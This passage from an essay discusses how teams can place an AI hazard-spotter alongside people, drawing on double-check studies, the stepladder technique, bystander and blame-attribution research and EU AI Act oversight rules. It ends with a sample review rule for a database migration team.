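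Real instructions for double checks often hide only part of the first person's work from the second. Health PEI's *How to Perform an Independent Double Check* (2026), from the health authority of Prince Edward Island in Canada, has the second person do every calculation without looking at the first person's, but then inspect what a colleague has already prepared. In a 2016 study that ISMP cites, only a quarter of practitioners thought independence was essential to a good double check, and three-quarters preferred to check together.

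ISMP is more optimistic about double checks than the hospital studies by Westbrook and colleagues justify. Its figure of up to 95% of errors detected comes from studies of dispensing medicines, not of nurses giving them on a ward. ISMP's *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers From Using Them* disputes the conclusions that a 2019 systematic review drew from weak evidence. ISMP recommends only a few double checks, at the points of greatest danger, and names diffusion of responsibility as one reason that checks fail.

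ISMP's advice on choosing those points is the most useful part for deciding where to place an AI. ISMP prefers a barcode scanner to a second person for verifying that a nurse has the right drug, dose and patient. A second person may be the better choice for checking the settings on an infusion pump, or tubes that someone may have mixed up. ISMP also describes a hospital that might find, on review, that a prescriber, the electronic record, a nurse practitioner and several pharmacists all calculate a cancer patient's body surface area, while nobody verifies that the chemotherapy is for the right day of the treatment cycle. Adding another check of the surface area would make that hospital look more careful, but still nobody would be verifying the treatment day.

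Telling people exactly what to check can also make a large difference. In a 2010 simulation that ISMP summarises, second nurses caught 15% of wrong-patient errors with one checklist and 80% with another that specifically prompted them to verify the patient's identifiers. Asking "Which programs outside this team write to the old database?" gives people a similarly specific check, unlike asking "Any concerns about the plan?"

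### Who speaks first

A rule can also set the order in which people speak. In the stepladder technique, two people start a discussion and the other members of the group join one at a time. Each newcomer has already thought about the problem alone and presents their ideas before hearing the others'. The group discusses the problem after each person joins and makes no final decision until everyone has joined.

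In *Extending the Stepladder Technique*, Rogelberg and O'Connor (1998) tested this with 52 groups of four students. Each student first spent seven minutes alone ranking 12 items from a plane crash by their value for surviving in the cold. Half the groups then used the stepladder at their own pace, and half discussed the problem together from the start. The researchers scored each ranking by how closely it matched one by wilderness experts, with 100 as a perfect match.

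Stepladder groups averaged 59.1 and conventional groups 53.7. Working alone, the best member of each group averaged about 58 under both methods, so conventional groups typically did worse than their best member had. Only 23% of conventional groups beat their best member's score, compared with 62% of stepladder groups. The best member also had more influence than the others in stepladder groups, but not in conventional ones. This difference in influence is encouraging for the newcomer, who knows more than her colleagues about one point and is easy to overlook.

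Stepladder groups took more time than conventional groups, about 88 person-minutes compared with 50. Rogelberg and O'Connor don't think the extra time explains the result, because conventional groups that talked for longer did no better. But stepladder groups that took longer tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.37, just short of statistical significance), so time may have helped when groups used the stepladder.

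The technique's record is mixed. In the original 1992 experiment, which Rogelberg and O'Connor describe, 56% of stepladder groups beat their best member, compared with 13% of conventional groups. *Using the stepladder technique to improve team performance* reports better decisions among 160 management students on a moon-landing problem. Winquist and Franz (2008), in *Does the Stepladder Technique improve group decision making?*, reported several failed replications. The tasks were also quite unlike finding hazards, since everyone ranked the same list of items and nobody alone knew a fact the group needed. I would not want a safety rule to depend on this technique alone.

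According to *Listen First, Comment Later* in strategy+business, Andreas Mojzisch and Stefan Schulz-Hardt found in 2010 that groups choose better when members share new information first and hold their opinions until the end. An AI assistant that opens with "the plan looks sound apart from two problems" reverses this order if it gives its opinion before a newcomer to the team has shared what she knows.

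### Five places for an AI

A team could place an AI hazard-spotter in at least five ways.

| Arrangement | Who watches and speaks | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Only hazard-spotter | The AI | Tested with machines that don't converse |
| Backstop | Everyone keeps the full duty, and the AI checks as well | Tested with people and with machines, in parts |
| Divided fields | The AI covers what it can see, and a named person covers each area it can't | Parts tested with people, the whole untested |
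| AI speaks last | People give their views, then the AI gives its own | Tested with people, with mixed results |
| AI asks first | The AI asks named people for concerns, then gives its own | Tested with an AI for teamwork, untested for hazards |

A team gets the first arrangement by default if the lead tells the assistant to flag risks and says nothing else. This can work well when the machine can plainly see the hazards and finds them better than people do, as the robot did with the circuit boards. But nobody watches for other hazards, and Skitka's students often missed what their aid failed to announce. The lead can therefore reasonably leave column lengths to the assistant, but not "risks" in general.

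Using the AI as a backstop, as airlines are supposed to use a takeoff alarm, sounds safer, but it is hard to keep people watching and speaking up once the backstop has proved good. Ordering Skitka's crews to verify made no difference, while people in the Berlin control room kept checking when they expected individual feedback. An AI could help to provide that feedback. If each engineer hands in a list of hazards before seeing the assistant's, the lead can tell which of the assistant's findings each engineer missed. But this rewards engineers for finding what the assistant finds anyway, so the lead would need to give more credit for a real hazard that is missing from its list.

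Dividing the field is closest to how ISMP assigns work to scanners and nurses. It also uses the effect Moriarty found on the beach, where people who had agreed to watch a stranger's radio nearly always acted. The break-even figures give another reason to prefer it, because a team loses little if people relax only about the hazards the AI can see.

The weak point in this division is the boundary between what the AI watches and what people watch. Someone has to know what the AI can't see, and this changes whenever the company connects it to another system or it stops reading a channel. "Everything else" is also too broad to assign to a person. The newcomer can find out which billing programs use the old database, but she can't be responsible for every hazard that left no trace in the files. Each named person needs an area small enough to check and enough time to check it.

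If the AI speaks last, people can't copy its answer or be reassured by what it leaves out, which is also the advantage of a blinded check. But people who know that the AI's list is coming may still leave the obvious points to it. Requiring a list from every engineer would help with that, much as the stepladder technique makes each person who joins the group say something. If the AI reads the engineers' lists before writing its own, it may build on their concerns and miss what it would have found independently, so it should finish its list before reading theirs and post it after they have posted.

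An AI that asks named people for their concerns takes this further, because a direct question is harder to leave for somebody else to answer. At the end of Nixon and colleagues' five-week study, student teams rated their teamwork higher with an inviting AI than with a challenging one. Asking is also gentler than arguing, and Yan and colleagues found that contrarian AIs made people feel less safe. But a general invitation may achieve little. Claude Opus 5.5 failed to draw out the colleague who knew about the contaminated kitchen, and the hospital checklist worked much better when it named the item to check. To ask a specific question, the assistant needs some idea of what it is missing. For example, if it knows that the newcomer came from billing, it can ask her what billing runs at night.

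A team handling something important should probably combine these arrangements, because dividing the fields determines who watches and the last two determine when people speak. The backstop is worth keeping wherever the AI's field overlaps with a person's.

### When waiting is dangerous

An assistant that holds back its findings until people have spoken will deliver some warnings late, which can be fatal in aviation. The committee advising the FAA names Colgan Air flight 3407, Air France flight 447 and Asiana flight 214 as leading examples of crews failing to observe and respond to a critical event in time.

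Under the US flight rules in eCFR, a captain in an emergency may depart from prescribed procedures as far as safety requires. A dispatcher, who follows the flight from the ground, must tell the captain about any emergency that calls for immediate action. A dispatcher who can't reach the captain must declare the emergency and take any action he or she considers necessary. Whoever departs from the rules must send in a written report afterwards.

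A similar exception could let an AI assistant post a hazard at once if it might do damage before the human lists are due. If the lists are due at noon on Thursday, the assistant can wait until then to mention a nine-day-old backup it noticed that morning, but it should immediately report a script that has started deleting live records. The assistant will sometimes misjudge the urgency, and it should err toward posting early. An unnecessary early warning makes the team's judgments less independent on one point, whereas a late one may lead to lost data.

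The urgent warning should also go to one person by name, since the students in Korte's study were no more likely to help after hearing others express alarm.

Separate checking takes time even when nothing is urgent. Having four engineers each spend half an hour reading is reasonable for moving a company's order records, which happens once, but far too much for a change to a button.

A rule that gives everyone the whole duty is easier to write than one that divides it, but also easier to ignore. When experimenters made every child in a trick-or-treating group responsible for the candy they gave away, the amount per child rose only in the smaller groups. Airlines require both pilots to watch, but they also give one of them the title of pilot monitoring, the callouts and the duty to take over.

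### More blame afterwards, less control beforehand

People who share a job with an AI may get more of the blame when something goes wrong. Nyilasy and colleagues tested this in four studies with 1,801 people, who read about a bank employee processing loan applications with either an AI system or a colleague. Sometimes participants were asked to imagine being that employee. In the story, an audit then found that the team had made a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants or lending more than customers could repay, but nothing indicated which partner had caused it. Participants divided the responsibility on a scale from 0 to 100.

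Participants assigned the human about 7 to 14 points more when the partner was an AI. In the first study, people gave themselves an average of 48 points with an AI partner and 41 with a human one. The seriousness of the mistake made no significant difference. People blamed the employee more when the partner was an AI, both for a filing error that cost another team some overtime and for falsified financial records.

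Nyilasy and colleagues propose that the effect arises because people think an AI has less freedom to act otherwise. In the study that measured this, perceived autonomy accounted statistically for a little under half of the effect. However, participants rated autonomy after assigning responsibility, so some may have adjusted one answer to fit the other. The researchers didn't preregister any of the four studies, all of which used imagined events at a bank.

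People also disagreed more than the averages suggest. With a human partner, their answers tended to cluster near an even split, but with an AI they were much more spread out. Four engineers could therefore start a project with very different ideas about who will be responsible for the assistant's mistakes, and not find out until it makes one.

The feeling of control seems to move in the opposite direction. In the experiments by Le and colleagues, people felt less in control when the artificial partner Bobby could also act. The two findings are compatible because one concerns control during a simple game and the other concerns blame after an imagined failure. If both hold at work, an engineer may feel less in charge of a plan while she can still change it and more responsible once it has failed.

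Expecting the blame might make the newcomer more careful. Nobody has shown this, since the participants learned about the mistake only after it had happened, when they had no work left to change. The earlier accountability studies suggest that a general warning about blame would do little. It would also be unfair to hold her responsible for whatever the assistant can't see, but fair to hold her responsible for whether she asked the billing team what runs at night.

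Some laws already prevent organisations from delegating responsibility along with the work. The eCFR regulations for charter flights and similar operations let an airline's director of operations delegate the tasks of starting, diverting and ending a flight, but "he may not delegate the responsibility" for them.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act addresses over-reliance on high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or lending. Providers must enable the people overseeing a system to understand its limitations, stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output, and override or stop it. With some exceptions, nobody may act on an identification made by certain biometric systems until at least two competent people have separately verified it, which is close to an independent double check.

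Knowing that automation makes errors offers only modest protection against a hazard the machine doesn't flag. Teaching Skitka's crews about these errors did not reduce the number of unannounced events they missed. The duty to explain a system's limitations may be more useful, because the explanation can help people know where to look.

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and lending, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Anyone who has to comply should check which date is in force. An assistant that reviews migration plans would probably not count as high-risk, so the team will have to write its own rule.

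### A rule for the migration team

The lead could post the following on Wednesday, three days before the move:

1. Everyone reads the whole plan and sends me a list of concerns by noon on Thursday, before seeing anyone else's list or the assistant's.
2. Each of us also owns one area. The author of the script owns the copying of the data. The server engineer owns the backups and the way back to the old database if the move fails. Our newest colleague owns the programs outside this team that use the old database, and will ask billing what runs at night. I own the schedule and anything that fits nowhere else.
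3. The assistant reviews the plan, the script and the server settings. It sends its list to a private thread, which I will open once all our own lists are in. If something could do damage before then, it posts in the channel at once and names the owner.
4. Its list begins with what it read, when it read it and what it could not open. For each system it could not open, it asks the owner a question.
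5. On Thursday afternoon I post all the lists. The owner answers every warning in his or her area, whoever gave it. If you get no answer, ask again, and then come to me. Any of us can stop the move.
6. If the assistant has posted no list, it has not reviewed the plan. If its list leaves something out, that tells us nothing about the systems it could not open.

Nobody has tested this combination, and the parts have only the support described above. It does give the team several chances to bring up the billing program. The newcomer has an area that includes it and a particular question to ask. If she forgets, the assistant should list the billing system as something it couldn't open and ask her what billing writes to the old database. The server engineer can do a reasonableness check by comparing the programs in the plan with the accounts in the old database's access log, where an account that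 connects at two every morning ought to stand out. If the assistant can also read that log, it can see the billing program's connections too.

The rule depends on the lead knowing that the newcomer used to work in billing. Only the general reading in the first point and the lead's own catch-all area cover hazards that nobody thought to assign, and these are the parts most open to loafing. The lead could make the first point more specific by asking each engineer to name one thing they know about the old database that isn't in the plan. Seth and Edmondson advise leaders to be open about their own fallibility, so she could begin with something she isn't sure of.

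People will also change the plan after Thursday, and the assistant may have stopped reading by then. An hour before the move, the lead should mention the assistant by name and ask what it has read since it posted its list. If it doesn't answer, she should treat every change made since the list as one the assistant hasn't reviewed.
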